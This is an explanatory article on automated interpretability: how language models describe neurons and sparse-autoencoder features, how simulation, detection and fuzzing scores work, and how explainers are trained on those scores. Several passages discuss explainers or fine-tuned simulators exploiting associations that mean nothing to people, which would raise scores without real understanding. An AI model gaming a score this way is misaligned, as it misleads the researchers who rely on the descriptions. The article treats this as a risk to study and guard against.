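# Training language models to describe neurons and features using simulation scores

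## Neurons, features and automatic descriptions of them

Automated interpretability uses language models to describe, in ordinary words, what the internal parts of a neural network respond to. In its most common form, one model, the explainer, writes a short description of a part. A second model, the simulator, uses that description to predict how strongly the part will respond to each word of a new text. The closer the predictions are to the actual values, the higher the description's simulation score. Researchers first used the score to grade descriptions and later began training explainers on it. This raises the questions of how much the training helps and whether higher-scoring descriptions are also more accurate.

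### Neurons and features

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a list of numbers and transforms those numbers through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, an attention layer brings in information from earlier tokens and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer then transforms the result. The units of the MLP layer are its neurons. For each token, a neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, using learned weights, and applies a fixed function to the sum. The resulting number is the neuron's activation at that token. GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 48 MLP layers of 6,400 neurons each, or 307,200 neurons in all.

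The obvious way to find out what a neuron does is to look at the texts that activate it strongly. For some neurons these texts clearly have something in common, but for many they do not. Anthropic's research summary *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In a well-known vision model, one neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

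*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) argues that if a layer has *n* neurons and reacts to a much larger number *m* of distinct patterns, the average neuron must respond to more than one of them. The paper also looked for neurons that respond to 21 two-word phrases whose meaning differs from that of their parts, such as "prime factors". On a wider body of text, the neurons it found also activated on a huge variety of unrelated word sequences.

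The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated patterns, is superposition, in which a layer represents more patterns than it has dimensions. In the account introduced in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) and surveyed by Shi, Li and colleagues in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), each pattern has its own direction in the space of a layer's numbers, and the layer's state is the sum of the directions of the patterns in the current text. A space of 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another. If there are more patterns, some directions overlap, and a reading along one of them picks up a little of the others. The overlap causes little error as long as most patterns are absent from most texts, because two overlapping patterns then seldom occur together. Much of the evidence for this comes from small artificial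 networks, and *Toy Models of Superposition* presents superposition in real networks as a suspicion. Shi and colleagues add that a neuron can be polysemantic without any overlap, because the directions may not line up with individual neurons. In either case, one would look for a single meaning in a direction that runs across many neurons.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an extra network that researchers train to find such directions. Its input is the internal state of the model under study at one token, a list of numbers $\phi(x)$. In the notation of Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, an encoder first computes

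$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W(\phi(x) - b_d) + b_e\big)_i$$

for each of $m$ features, where $m$ is much larger than the length of $\phi(x)$. A decoder then rebuilds the state:

$$\hat{\phi}(x) = b_d + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

The autoencoder learns the matrix $W$, the offsets $b_e$ and $b_d$, and the directions $d_i$. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training pushes the rebuilt state towards the original while penalising or capping the number of features active at once, so each state is rebuilt as a sum of a few directions out of many thousands. The activation of feature $i$ at token $x$ is $f_i(x)$. A feature has one activation per token, like a neuron, so a procedure that describes neurons from their activations also works on features.

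Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, split a layer of 512 neurons in a one-layer transformer into more than 4,000 features this way, and found many of them interpretable. A feature may still have more than one meaning. Zhang and Wang asked a language model to rank three texts by how strongly a feature would respond to them, using only the feature's description. In one family of autoencoders for the Pythia language models, the ranking was fully correct 61% of the time for the features that carry the largest share of the total activation, and 66 to 70% of the time for the rest. In their GPT-2 Small autoencoders, the ranking was correct slightly more often for the features with the largest share.

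### The procedure of May 2023

For years, people wrote these descriptions by hand, looking through high-activation examples one neuron at a time. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) reports one of the largest such efforts, which produced training data for MILAN, a system that describes neurons in vision models. Crowd workers saw the image regions that most activated a neuron and wrote down what the regions had in common. Three workers labelled each of 20,000 neurons, for a total of 60,000 annotations. GPT-2 XL, a small model by present standards, has about fifteen times as many neurons as were labelled.

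In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues used GPT-4 to describe neurons in GPT-2 XL, the subject model. The paper was published on 9 May 2023, when GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest model.

They first ran GPT-2 XL over 60,000 random 64-token excerpts of its training data, as Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues recount in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023). They recorded every neuron's activation at every token, which gave 3.84 million activations per neuron. For each neuron, they then took the five excerpts that contained its highest activations, called its exemplars.

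In the first step, GPT-4 acts as the explainer: it receives the exemplars as a list of tokens, each with its activation, and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to. According to Zhang and Wang, the team set negative activations to zero, scaled the rest to a range from 0 to 10 and rounded them to whole numbers. For neurons active on fewer than 20% of tokens, a modified prompt singles out the tokens with non-zero values, because long runs of zeros would otherwise obscure the pattern. The Decoder quotes one resulting description: "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment".

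GPT-4 then acts as the simulator. It gets the description and some new excerpts without their activations, and predicts each token's activation as a whole number from 0 to 10. Given the description about movies and a sentence about a director reshooting a scene, a good simulator would assign high numbers to "director" and "scene" and zeros to nearly all other tokens.

The last step scores the description by the correlation between the simulated activations and those GPT-2 XL produced on the same excerpts. The score is 1 when the two rise and fall in exact proportion and about 0 when the description is of no help. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) report in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* that the scores OpenAI released were based on ten excerpts per neuron, five with top activations and five drawn at random. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024)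 gives the rationale that a good description should let a model or a person predict what the neuron will do.

No human takes part in any of this once the prompts exist.

### Results and stated limits

The team published a description and a score for each of the 307,200 neurons. OpenAI reported that over 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8, which it took to mean that, according to GPT-4, they accounted for most of the neuron's behaviour where it was most active. Huang and colleagues later counted about 1,700 in the released data, which is still well under 1% of the total. The vast majority of descriptions scored poorly, and OpenAI considered most of the neurons that GPT-4 described well not very interesting.

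Lee and colleagues repeated the procedure on neurons drawn at random from all 48 layers. They had GPT-4 describe the neurons with OpenAI's original prompt and used a weaker model, GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, as simulator. The average score was 0.12. Neurons that had scored above 0.35 in OpenAI's data averaged 0.23 in the repeat. Part of that drop is expected because the neurons were picked for their high scores, and part may come from the weaker simulator, since a good description can score low if the simulator predicts badly from it.

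High scores are concentrated in the early layers, and scores fall steeply as the subject model gets larger. OpenAI suggested that later layers may be harder to describe. More capable explainer models wrote higher-scoring descriptions, but even GPT-4's descriptions scored lower than those written by human contractors.

Three changes raised the scores. The first was using a larger explainer. The second was training subject models with different activation functions (the fixed function inside each neuron), which produced neurons that were easier to describe. The third, revision, matters most for later work. GPT-4 proposed possible counterexamples to its own description, the team measured the neuron's activations on them, and GPT-4 rewrote the description using the results. An explainer that has seen only five high-activation excerpts has little evidence about where the neuron is inactive, and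 Bills and colleagues noticed during the project that descriptions tended to be too broad.

They also tried describing directions in a layer instead of single neurons. Starting from a random direction, they had GPT-4 describe it and simulate its activations, then held the simulated values fixed and adjusted the direction to raise the correlation, and repeated the cycle. According to *Automated Interpretability*, class notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), the directions found this way in layer 10 reached an average score of 0.718, against 0.147 for that layer's neurons. Because the search optimised the score itself, the result does not establish that GPT-2 XL uses those directions. It does suggest that choosing neurons as the unit to describe holds scores down. Five months later, Bricken and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which supply other units to describe.

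OpenAI acknowledged that a short description cannot fully capture a neuron with complex behaviour. The neuron may be highly polysemantic, or it may represent a single concept that people have no word for. The method also describes only what makes a neuron activate, not what the activation then does. In OpenAI's example, a neuron that activates on full stops might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might add one to a count of sentences, and the description would be the same in both cases.

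A description records a correlation between a neuron and certain kinds of text but does not explain the mechanism that produces it, so even a high-scoring description may do very badly on texts unlike those used to score it. Such failures are easy to observe. Huang and colleagues examined a neuron with the high-scoring description "days of the week". It activated on a sentence about a music class every Wednesday, as expected, but it did not activate on one that began with "Thursday", and it did activate on a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

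OpenAI also called the whole procedure "quite compute intensive". The released data contain small errors. In August 2023, in a notice reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *Automated interpretability* page, OpenAI disclosed that it had run the GPT-2 models with a slightly different activation function from the original. The median error was 0.009 for GPT-2 Small.

### Why the score led to training

A low score has two possible causes, apart from a weak simulator. The neuron may have no good short description, or one may exist that the explainer missed. Training the explainer can only help in the second case. The 2023 results contain evidence that this case occurs: people described neurons better than GPT-4 did, larger explainers did better than smaller ones, and revision improved descriptions of the same neurons.

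Lee and colleagues tried to improve the explanations with new prompts. One replaced OpenAI's long list of tokens and activation values with the plain text of each excerpt, followed by a list of its most active tokens. This prompt was less than half as long, and with GPT-3.5 as explainer it raised the average score on random neurons from 0.096 to 0.125. With GPT-4 as explainer, none of the new prompts made a statistically significant difference to the scores.

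When OpenAI published the method, it wrote that it could now use machine-learning techniques to improve the descriptions. Those techniques need large amounts of feedback that separates good descriptions from bad ones. People could provide it for a few thousand neurons, but sparse autoencoders raised the number of units to describe into the millions. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that describing 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with an open model and a cheaper scoring method, compared with about $200,000 with earlier methods. At MILAN's rate of three people per unit, describing the same features would take 4.5 million human annotations.

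Researchers soon applied the 2023 procedure to features. Bricken and colleagues used it on the features they had found, and in the later *Jumping Ahead* (2024), Gemini Flash, a Google model, was both explainer and simulator for 1,000 features from each autoencoder.

The simulation score provides the training signal without human labels. A program can score several descriptions of one feature and keep the highest-scoring one, pair a high-scoring one with a low-scoring one, or pass the scores to a training algorithm as rewards.

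The simulation score may not be a safe training target, because a description could in principle help the simulator through some code that means nothing to a human reader. Atkinson and Feucht report that the OpenAI team tested for this by asking people which descriptions they preferred, and people preferred the higher-scoring ones. The team also compared the correlation-based score with a more compute-intensive test that writes the simulated activations into the network, and found the score a reasonable stand-in. Both checks used descriptions from a model that had not been trained to raise the score, whereas later groups fine-tuned explainers on the highest-scoring descriptions.

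## How a simulation score is computed

A simulation score is a number between −1 and 1, computed from one neuron or feature, one description of it and a set of texts. William Saunders devised the first version as part of the team behind Bills and colleagues (2023). Later groups have mostly kept the arithmetic but changed the texts or the simulator. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes in detail one such version, used to score descriptions for all 458,752 MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

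### From activations to a correlation

The subject model first processes the evaluation texts, producing a real activation $a_t$ at every token $t$. Raw activations have no common unit. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) studied two models, and autoencoder feature activations reach single digits in one and hundreds or thousands in the other. The procedure therefore uses activations rescaled to 0–10, so that the simulator has one scale for every neuron.

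The simulator then has to predict these values from the description. A language model's raw output is a probability for every possible next token, so there is no need to settle on one number. The procedure looks up the probabilities of the values 0 to 10 and takes their weighted average, the expected value:

$$s_t = \sum_{v=0}^{10} v \, p_t(v)$$

Here $p_t(v)$ is the probability the simulator gives to the value $v$ at token $t$. If it gives probability 0.25 to the value 6, 0.5 to 7 and 0.25 to 8, the simulated activation is 7. If it gives probability 0.5 to each of 0 and 10, the simulated activation is 5.

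This step only works with models that expose their token probabilities, which according to Choi and colleagues rules out most proprietary ones. Lee and colleagues could not use GPT-4 as their simulator for this reason.

The last step pools all tokens of all evaluation texts into one list of pairs $(a_t, s_t)$ and computes the Pearson correlation coefficient over the list:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(s_t - \bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t - \bar s)^2}}$$

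Here $\bar a$ and $\bar s$ are the average real and simulated activations. A token adds to the numerator when both of its values lie on the same side of their averages, and the denominator keeps the score between −1 and 1. Pooling matters for texts on which the neuron does not activate. The real activations in such a text are all zero, so scoring it alone would mean dividing by zero. In the pooled list, these zeros lower the score of any description that led the simulator to predict activations there.

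Take a text of five tokens with real activations (0, 0, 8, 2, 0) and simulated activations (0, 1, 7, 4, 0).

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Token 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation (mean 2) | 0 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Simulated activation (mean 2.4) | 0 | 1 | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| Real minus its mean | −2 | −2 | 6 | 0 | −2 |
| Simulated minus its mean | −2.4 | −1.4 | 4.6 | 1.6 | −2.4 |
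| Product of the two differences | 4.8 | 2.8 | 27.6 | 0 | 4.8 |

The products add up to 40. The squared differences add up to 48 for the real activations and 37.2 for the simulated ones, so

$$r = \frac{40}{\sqrt{48 \times 37.2}} \approx 0.95$$

Halving every simulated value, to (0, 0.5, 3.5, 2, 0), halves both the numerator and the second square root, so $r$ stays at 0.95. Adding a constant to every simulated value also leaves $r$ unchanged. The score therefore measures whether the simulator put high and low values in the right places and in the right proportion. It does not penalise a simulator that underestimates every activation by the same factor. Putting the values in the wrong places lowers the score. For example, simulated activations of (0, 8, 0, 2, 0), with the peak one token too early, give $r$ = −0.33.

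The square of $r$ is easier to interpret than $r$ itself because it is the share of the variation in real activations that a linear fit to the simulated ones accounts for. A score of 0.95 corresponds to about 90%, a score of 0.5 to 25%, and a score of 0.12, the average that Lee and colleagues measured on random GPT-2 XL neurons, to about 1.4%.

### The texts behind the score

In the worked example, the third token contributes 27.6 of the 40 in the numerator. Strong activations dominate the correlation, so the score depends heavily on how many the evaluation texts contain.

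Most neurons are inactive on most text, so a random sample may contain few of a neuron's activations, as Atkinson and Feucht point out. For this reason, and because neurons are often polysemantic, the 2023 team used its mixture of top-activating and random excerpts as well as random text alone. Scores on the mixture were higher, partly because the task is easier.

Choi and colleagues also scored each neuron on a mixture of excerpts, the 20 with the highest activations and 5 drawn at random. Their corpus combined LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million chatbot conversations, with 10 billion tokens of web text. They cut it into excerpts of at most 95 tokens, 30 of which were the fixed opening of a Llama chat, and divided the excerpts into three equal parts. The explainer was given exemplars from the first part only, the scoring excerpts came from the second, and the third was used for final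 comparisons. With 25 excerpts, a score is computed from at most 2,375 pairs of real and simulated activations.

The top 20 excerpts test whether the description picks out the tokens on which the neuron is most active. The 5 random excerpts penalise descriptions that are too broad. If a description fits nearly any text, the simulator will also predict activity on the random excerpts, where the neuron is mostly inactive, and the correlation drops. Five excerpts are a mild test, and later sections discuss how broad descriptions pass it.

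Llama's neurons add a complication, because they can go far below zero. Each is the product of two terms,

$$\phi(z) = \mathrm{SiLU}(w_1 \cdot z)\,(w_2 \cdot z)$$

where $z$ is the layer's input, $w_1$ and $w_2$ are learned weights and SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. The second factor can have either sign. Choi and colleagues therefore collected exemplars for the most positive and the most negative activations separately, and each neuron got two descriptions and two scores. The two sides sometimes turn out to be related. One neuron has its most negative activations on places in the Pacific Northwest, such as Puget Sound, and its most positive on phrases such as "east coast" and "eastern sierra".

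Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a score from 20 top excerpts is weak evidence of how well a description fits moderate activations. They found cases where the behaviour they wanted to explain depended on neurons at lower activity, where a description written and scored on top excerpts may not hold. Scores from different mixtures of excerpts are also not comparable. For most layers of Llama, the most common scores were close to or above 0.5, whereas for GPT-2 XL in 2023 they were mostly near 0. The two projects differed in subject model, corpus, simulator and number of descriptions tried per neuron, so this gap does not measure how much descriptions improved.

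### Prompted and fine-tuned simulators

The simulators used in 2023 were general-purpose models prompted with instructions, a few solved examples, the description and the text. Bills and colleagues sped up simulation with an "all at once" prompt, which puts a placeholder after every token of the text so that the model makes its predictions for all tokens in one pass instead of one pass per token.

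This was still too slow for Choi and colleagues, who wanted to score 25 candidate descriptions for each of nearly half a million neurons and each sign of activation, about 23 million scores in all. Simulating from a prompt alone is hard enough to require a large model, and the placeholders and separators make the prompt long.

So they fine-tuned a small simulator from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the same model whose neurons they were describing. Its input is a description followed by a plain text, such as "phrases indicating due dates or deadlines for submissions or applications" and then "Submissions are due September 1st". At each token of the text, it predicts the neuron's activation as a whole number from 0 to 10, instead of predicting the next word. Training counts errors only on the text's tokens. Since the model has learned the task, it needs no instructions, solved examples or placeholders.

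Ideally, the training data would pair real activations with accurate descriptions. But writing such descriptions by hand takes a lot of work, and the project's purpose was to produce them automatically. The team worked around the lack of them in two stages.

1. They sampled 2,000 neurons across all layers and added 109 more that had at least one description mentioning a special token. With two signs per neuron, this made 4,218 sets of 25 excerpts, or 105,450 texts. They paired each text with a description chosen at random from those an explainer had written for that neuron, whether good or bad, and trained for 1,500 steps with 64 texts per step.
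2. They took a fresh sample of 2,000 neurons, scored all their candidate descriptions with the first simulator and kept only the best one for each. They paired that description with 5 of the neuron's 25 excerpts and fine-tuned a second simulator for 650 steps with 32 texts per step.

The second simulator did all the later scoring. Its training descriptions were better than random ones as measured by the first simulator, so any systematic error in the first could carry over to the second. Neither stage involved human judgement.

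Those 109 descriptions mention special tokens, which chat models use to mark the start of a text, the start and end of the label that names a speaker, and the end of a turn. Some neurons respond to exactly these tokens, so a good description has to mention them. But the simulator uses the same tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) as the subject model, and at first it could not score a description that contained a special token. The team added four new tokens to the vocabulary and replaced each special token in the simulator's input with one of the new ones.

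With the fine-tuned simulator, scoring all the candidates took 2,891 hours of graphics-processor time and cost $5,174, about $225 for every million descriptions.

Choi and colleagues scored the same descriptions of 100 random neurons with two simulators, the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with the 2023 prompt. Automated descriptions averaged 0.61 with the fine-tuned model and 0.38 with the prompted one, and a human expert's descriptions averaged 0.55 and 0.34. Changing the simulator moved the averages by more than 0.2, while changing from human to automated descriptions moved them by 0.04 to 0.06. The automated descriptions scored higher than the human ones for 75 of the 100 neurons with the fine-tuned model and for 65 with the prompted one.

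Choi and colleagues expected the gap between the simulators, because fine-tuning makes a model better at simulating, especially on data like its training data, and they had not tried to improve the 2023 prompt. They also list as a limitation that a fine-tuned simulator can learn patterns, meaningless to a human reader, that link the wording of descriptions to activations. It may then give high scores to descriptions that people find less interpretable. For example, if the explainer tends to write "specific terms" for neurons that activate on the first word of a sentence, a simulator could learn to predict activation there, although no person would infer this from the phrase. Choi and colleagues propose having people write down the activations they would expect from a description and training the simulator on those, but they left this for future work.

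### Detection and fuzzing

Scoring takes less compute if the scoring model answers an easier question. In July 2024, EleutherAI proposed two scorers that work this way, detection and fuzzing, which its researchers developed further in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024). Neither needs a number for every token or access to a model's probabilities.

In detection, the scoring model sees the description and five short texts and decides which texts activate the feature. EleutherAI took five activating texts from each tenth of the feature's activation range, plus 20 random texts on which the feature was silent. Because there are 50 activating texts and only 20 silent ones, the score is balanced accuracy, the average of the model's accuracy on each group. Detection counts weak and moderate activations as much as strong ones, whereas the 20-plus-5 mixture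 almost entirely leaves out the weak and moderate ones.

A weakness of detection is that a scoring model may pick out the right texts for the wrong reason. If a feature activates on the word "director" and its description is "sentences about films", the description will do well at detection, since most texts that mention film directors are about films.

Fuzzing tests a description on individual tokens to close this gap. All the texts activate the feature, and each has some tokens marked with delimiters. In five of every seven texts, the marked tokens are the ones that activated the feature. In the other two, they are chosen at random from the tokens that did not activate it, with the same number marked on average. The scoring model uses the description to decide which texts are marked correctly. A description that names the right topic but the wrong words should fail this test.

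The savings are large. The table gives EleutherAI's measurements for a single prompt covering five texts, at prices of July 2024.

| | Detection or fuzzing | Simulation from a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the prompt | 778 | 24,075 |
| Tokens in the output | 12 | 1,598 |
| Cost per million features, GPT-4o mini | $125 | $4,700 |
| Cost per million features, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,540 | $96,000 |

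A complete detection score uses 70 texts, so it costs several times the amount in the table. The fine-tuned simulator of Choi and colleagues is in the same price range, at $225 per million descriptions with 25 excerpts each. The simulator must be trained first, while detection works with any capable chat model.

As a check, EleutherAI compared the averaged balanced accuracy of the two scorers with simulation scores for the same features and found a correlation of 0.61. It treated simulation as something a reasonable scorer should agree with to some extent, not as the correct answer. With both scorers, smaller and weaker scoring models give lower scores to the same description. The two scorers also agree with each other less than one might expect. Their scores did not correlate for descriptions that an explainer wrote from a random sample of a feature's texts.

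In fuzzing, the scoring model, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, mostly agreed with correct markings, but EleutherAI wrote that fuzzing "utterly fails to classify mislabeled examples". These examples should have been easy to reject because the wrong tokens were chosen at random. EleutherAI suspected that the task was too hard for the model.

### How much of a score comes from the pipeline

Papers report all these kinds of scores as if they were properties of the features. In July 2026, van der Ben and colleagues at ETH Zürich tested whether the scores are stable enough to be treated this way. They kept the features fixed, varied one part of the scoring pipeline at a time and measured how much the scores changed.

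They used sparse autoencoders for two subject models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, a multilingual Swiss model. For each experiment they aimed for about 250 active features per model, and Gemini Flash did all the scoring. They varied five things:

- the corpus: general web text from the Pile or from C4, Wikipedia, or computer code;
- the draw: five random selections of 10 texts from a feature's 100 most activating ones, each with a new description;
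- the explainer: Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini;
- the wording: the original description and three paraphrases with the same meaning;
- the architecture: three types of sparse autoencoder.

The researchers compute simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity scores. For purity, the scoring model rates each text 0, 1 or 2 according to how clearly it expresses the concept in the description. The researchers then remove the texts rated 1 and measure how well the feature's activation separates those rated 2 from those rated 0. Purity is high when the feature activates strongly only on texts about the concept.

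Their main measure of stability was the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC):

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

The term $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between features, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance among repeated scores of the same feature under changed conditions. An ICC near 1 means that a feature keeps its score relative to the others when the condition changes. An ICC near 0 means that almost none of the variation in scores comes from lasting differences between features. Estimates can fall slightly below 0 when repeated scores of one feature differ as much as scores of different features.

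| Changed condition | Share of variance, simulation | ICC, simulation | ICC, detection | ICC, fuzzing | ICC, purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 38% / 39% | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw | 50% / 47% | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 5% / 5% | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 4% / 5% | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |
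| Architecture | 2% / 3% | – | – | – | – |

In each cell, the first number is for Pythia-160M and the second for Apertus-8B. For simulation scores, corpus and draw together account for 86 to 88% of the variance in the table. The choice of explainer and the wording of the description together account for about 10%, and the type of autoencoder, which these scores are often used to compare, accounts for 2 to 3%. These five shares add up to about 100%, so they leave out differences between features and only compare the five sources with one another. The draw's share for Pythia-160M is 59% in the paper's main text but 50% in its appendix table.

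The percentages also do not cleanly separate the effect of the pipeline from that of the description, because each new draw and each new corpus also produced a new description. The wording experiment isolates the description better because it held the texts fixed. Paraphrases of the same description got similar simulation scores, with ICCs of 0.86 and 0.93. The same model wrote the paraphrases and did the scoring, which may have inflated these ICCs, but the ICC for Pythia-160M was still 0.80 when GPT-4o mini wrote the paraphrases.

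Feature 2208 of Pythia-160M is the opposite case, because the explainer wrote almost the same description, about algebraic equations and variable assignments, in each of five draws. The simulation scores were 0.25, 0.73, 0.50, −0.01 and −0.18, even though the first, second and fourth descriptions are identical as printed. The detection score was 0.65 in every draw. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that the noise comes from the texts used for scoring, and that similar descriptions don't guarantee similar scores.

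These results may not carry over to other simulation scores. With the simulation prompt printed in the appendix, the scoring model returns one number for each text, but the paper defines the score at the level of tokens. If the experiments used the prompt as printed, each correlation was computed from only a handful of numbers. The correlation between two unrelated series of ten numbers has a standard deviation of about 0.33, so scores could easily vary by several tenths by chance. Choi and colleagues had up to 2,375 pairs per score, so the chance variation in their scores should be far smaller, even though neighbouring tokens are not independent.

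The average score also varies oddly between draws. Over all features of Pythia-160M, it was 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12 in the five draws. For Apertus-8B it was 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13. If each feature got its own random texts, chance differences would average out over more than a hundred features, and the five averages would be nearly equal. Instead, the highest and lowest differ by more than 0.5, and the draws rank in the same order for two unrelated models. Something common to all features in a draw, perhaps the order or make-up of the texts, seems to have moved the scores. That would be a flaw in this set-up more than a property of simulation scoring, and it inflates the share of variance that the table assigns to the draw. A common shift cannot fully explain the variation between draws, because it would leave the ranking of features intact, and the ten top-scoring features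 in one draw overlapped with the ten in another no more than chance would predict.

Choi and colleagues found closer agreement between simulation scores. For 100 random neurons, they scored the same description of each neuron on two separate sets of texts, one from the second part of their corpus and one from the third. The two scores were highly correlated and differed by 0.04 on average. They probably agreed more closely because Choi and colleagues used more text per score and took the top excerpts from a far larger corpus.

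The other scorers also had weaknesses in the study. Detection was the most stable overall, but its scores varied little between features, with a standard deviation of about 0.05 in the draw experiment, so it did not separate features well either. Fuzzing scores changed when a paraphraser reworded the description without changing its meaning, and they averaged between 0.51 and 0.57, where 0.5 is chance. This fits EleutherAI's report that its scoring model could not recognise wrong markings.

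Corpus effects are harder to interpret, since a feature may genuinely respond to different things in code and in encyclopaedia articles. But rankings also disagreed between the Pile and C4, which are both general web text. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend that researchers repeat their scoring over several draws and report the ICC, along with the corpus, the sampling method, the number of draws and the explainer. They studied one scoring model and one layer per subject model, and don't claim that their results extend further. The study also doesn't test validity, and even a perfectly stable score can measure the wrong thing.

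### What this means for training on the score

Training an explainer requires less of the simulation score than comparing autoencoders across papers does, because the score only has to rank descriptions of the same neuron. If all the candidate descriptions are scored on the same texts, chance in the choice of texts affects them partly in the same way. Texts that are hard to simulate will tend to lower every candidate's score, and the ranking can stay the same. The score's stability under paraphrasing supports this, because it shows that on fixed texts the score depends mostly on what a description means.

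The ranking of candidate descriptions is still noisy. A description that scores 0.02 higher than another on one set of excerpts may score lower on the next, so a training set of winners with such small leads will contain many chosen by chance. Scoring on more excerpts reduces this problem, as does ignoring pairs with small score differences. Re-scoring the winners on texts not used to select them shows how much of their advantage was real.

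Simulation scores are less reliable for comparing explanations of different neurons. A neuron with no simple pattern gets a low score whatever the explainer writes, and a neuron that activates on one common word gets a high score from almost any sensible description. If a training method used the raw score as a reward, the reward would depend mostly on how easy the neuron is to explain. Subtracting the average score of all candidate explanations for the same neuron removes most of that effect, and choosing the best candidate for each neuron avoids it.

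The choice of simulator deserves as much attention as the choice of texts, because an explainer trained on a simulation score learns to write descriptions that work well for that particular simulator. If the simulator has picked up associations that no reader shares, the explainer will learn to use them because they raise its score. The simplest safeguard is to score the finished descriptions with a second simulator that was not used in training, as Choi and colleagues did with the prompted 70-billion-parameter model. This helps only partially, because two language models may share misreadings that a person would not make.

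## Picking the best of many descriptions and training on it

The most direct way to use a score that ranks descriptions of a neuron is to generate many descriptions and keep the one that scores highest. In October 2024, Choi and colleagues did this for every MLP neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They also fine-tuned two explainers on the highest-scoring descriptions so that they would need fewer attempts to produce a good one. Both explainers were small models, GPT-4o-mini and an 8-billion-parameter Llama, whereas in 2023 Bills and colleagues had used OpenAI's newest model at the time.

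### How the selection works

For one neuron and one sign of its activations, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Find the texts in the first third of the corpus on which the neuron's activations are most extreme. These are the exemplars.
2. Put 10 to 20 exemplars into a prompt with one solved example, and have the explainer write a description.
3. Do this $k$ times, with a new random choice of exemplars and solved example each time.
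4. Give each description $h_j$ a simulation score $r(h_j)$, using the fine-tuned simulator and 25 excerpts from the second third of the corpus.
5. Keep the winner, $h^* = \arg\max_j r(h_j)$.
6. Collect the winners for a few thousand neurons and fine-tune an explainer to write $h^*$ directly from the exemplars.

Steps 1 to 5 are best-of-k selection, and step 6 is distillation. Step 3 uses random choices so that the candidates differ, because choosing among near-copies would not help.

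Neuron 8883 in layer 31 (L31/N8883) shows how far apart the candidates can be. Its exemplars include a notice in capitals telling shareholders that they will be "ABLE" to get a free copy, a Russian sentence about data sets, a bug report marked "NOTABUG" and an Italian sentence about black holes that contains the word "stabilito". They have no topic or language in common, but each contains the letters "ab" in the Latin or Cyrillic alphabet. Five sampled descriptions of the neuron's positive activations received these scores:

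| Description | Simulation score |
|---|---|
| specific terms related to technical information or official documentation | 0.01 |
| specific delimited terms, particularly technical ones | 0.04 |
| mentions of stability, reliability, or questions about quality | 0.08 |
| tokens with specific capitalized letters, especially "A", "B" | 0.28 |
| word fragments "ab", "stab", "LAB", "CAB", "aty", "НАБ", "EB" | 0.86 |

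The description scoring 0.04 seems to be partly about the prompt, which puts brackets around the active tokens. The one about stability was probably a guess from fragments such as "stab". Only the last, a list of fragments, gives the simulator something to match in any text, though such a list may be a way of gaming the score rather than a real description.

These five numbers are enough to show what selection does to the average. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), a study of models optimised against imperfect reward scores, gives the formula. Sort $N$ candidates from worst to best and draw $n$ of them at random. The candidate at rank $i$ is then the best of those drawn with probability

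$$P_i = \binom{i-1}{n-1} \Big/ \binom{N}{n}$$

For L31/N8883, the expected score of the kept description is 0.25 with one draw, 0.45 with two, 0.61 with three, 0.74 with four and 0.86 with all five. The score rises mostly because more draws are more likely to include the one good description. A method that wrote only one description would most likely have recorded this neuron as impossible to describe well.

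### Which prompts worked

Choi and colleagues tested three choices in the explainer's prompt. Each test used GPT-4o-mini before any fine-tuning.

The first was how to show activations. The 2023 prompt listed each token next to its activation, which breaks up the text. Choi and colleagues kept the text whole and put double curly brackets around tokens with activations above a cutoff, much as Lee and colleagues had tried. They set the cutoff so that every prompt had at least three highlighted tokens. Descriptions written from the highlighted text scored higher on 2,000 neurons with the fine-tuned simulator, but that simulator had learned from descriptions written in the highlighted format, so the comparison favoured highlighting. They repeated the test with the prompted 70-billion-parameter simulator, using only 100 neurons because of the compute required, and highlighting again gave higher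 scores.

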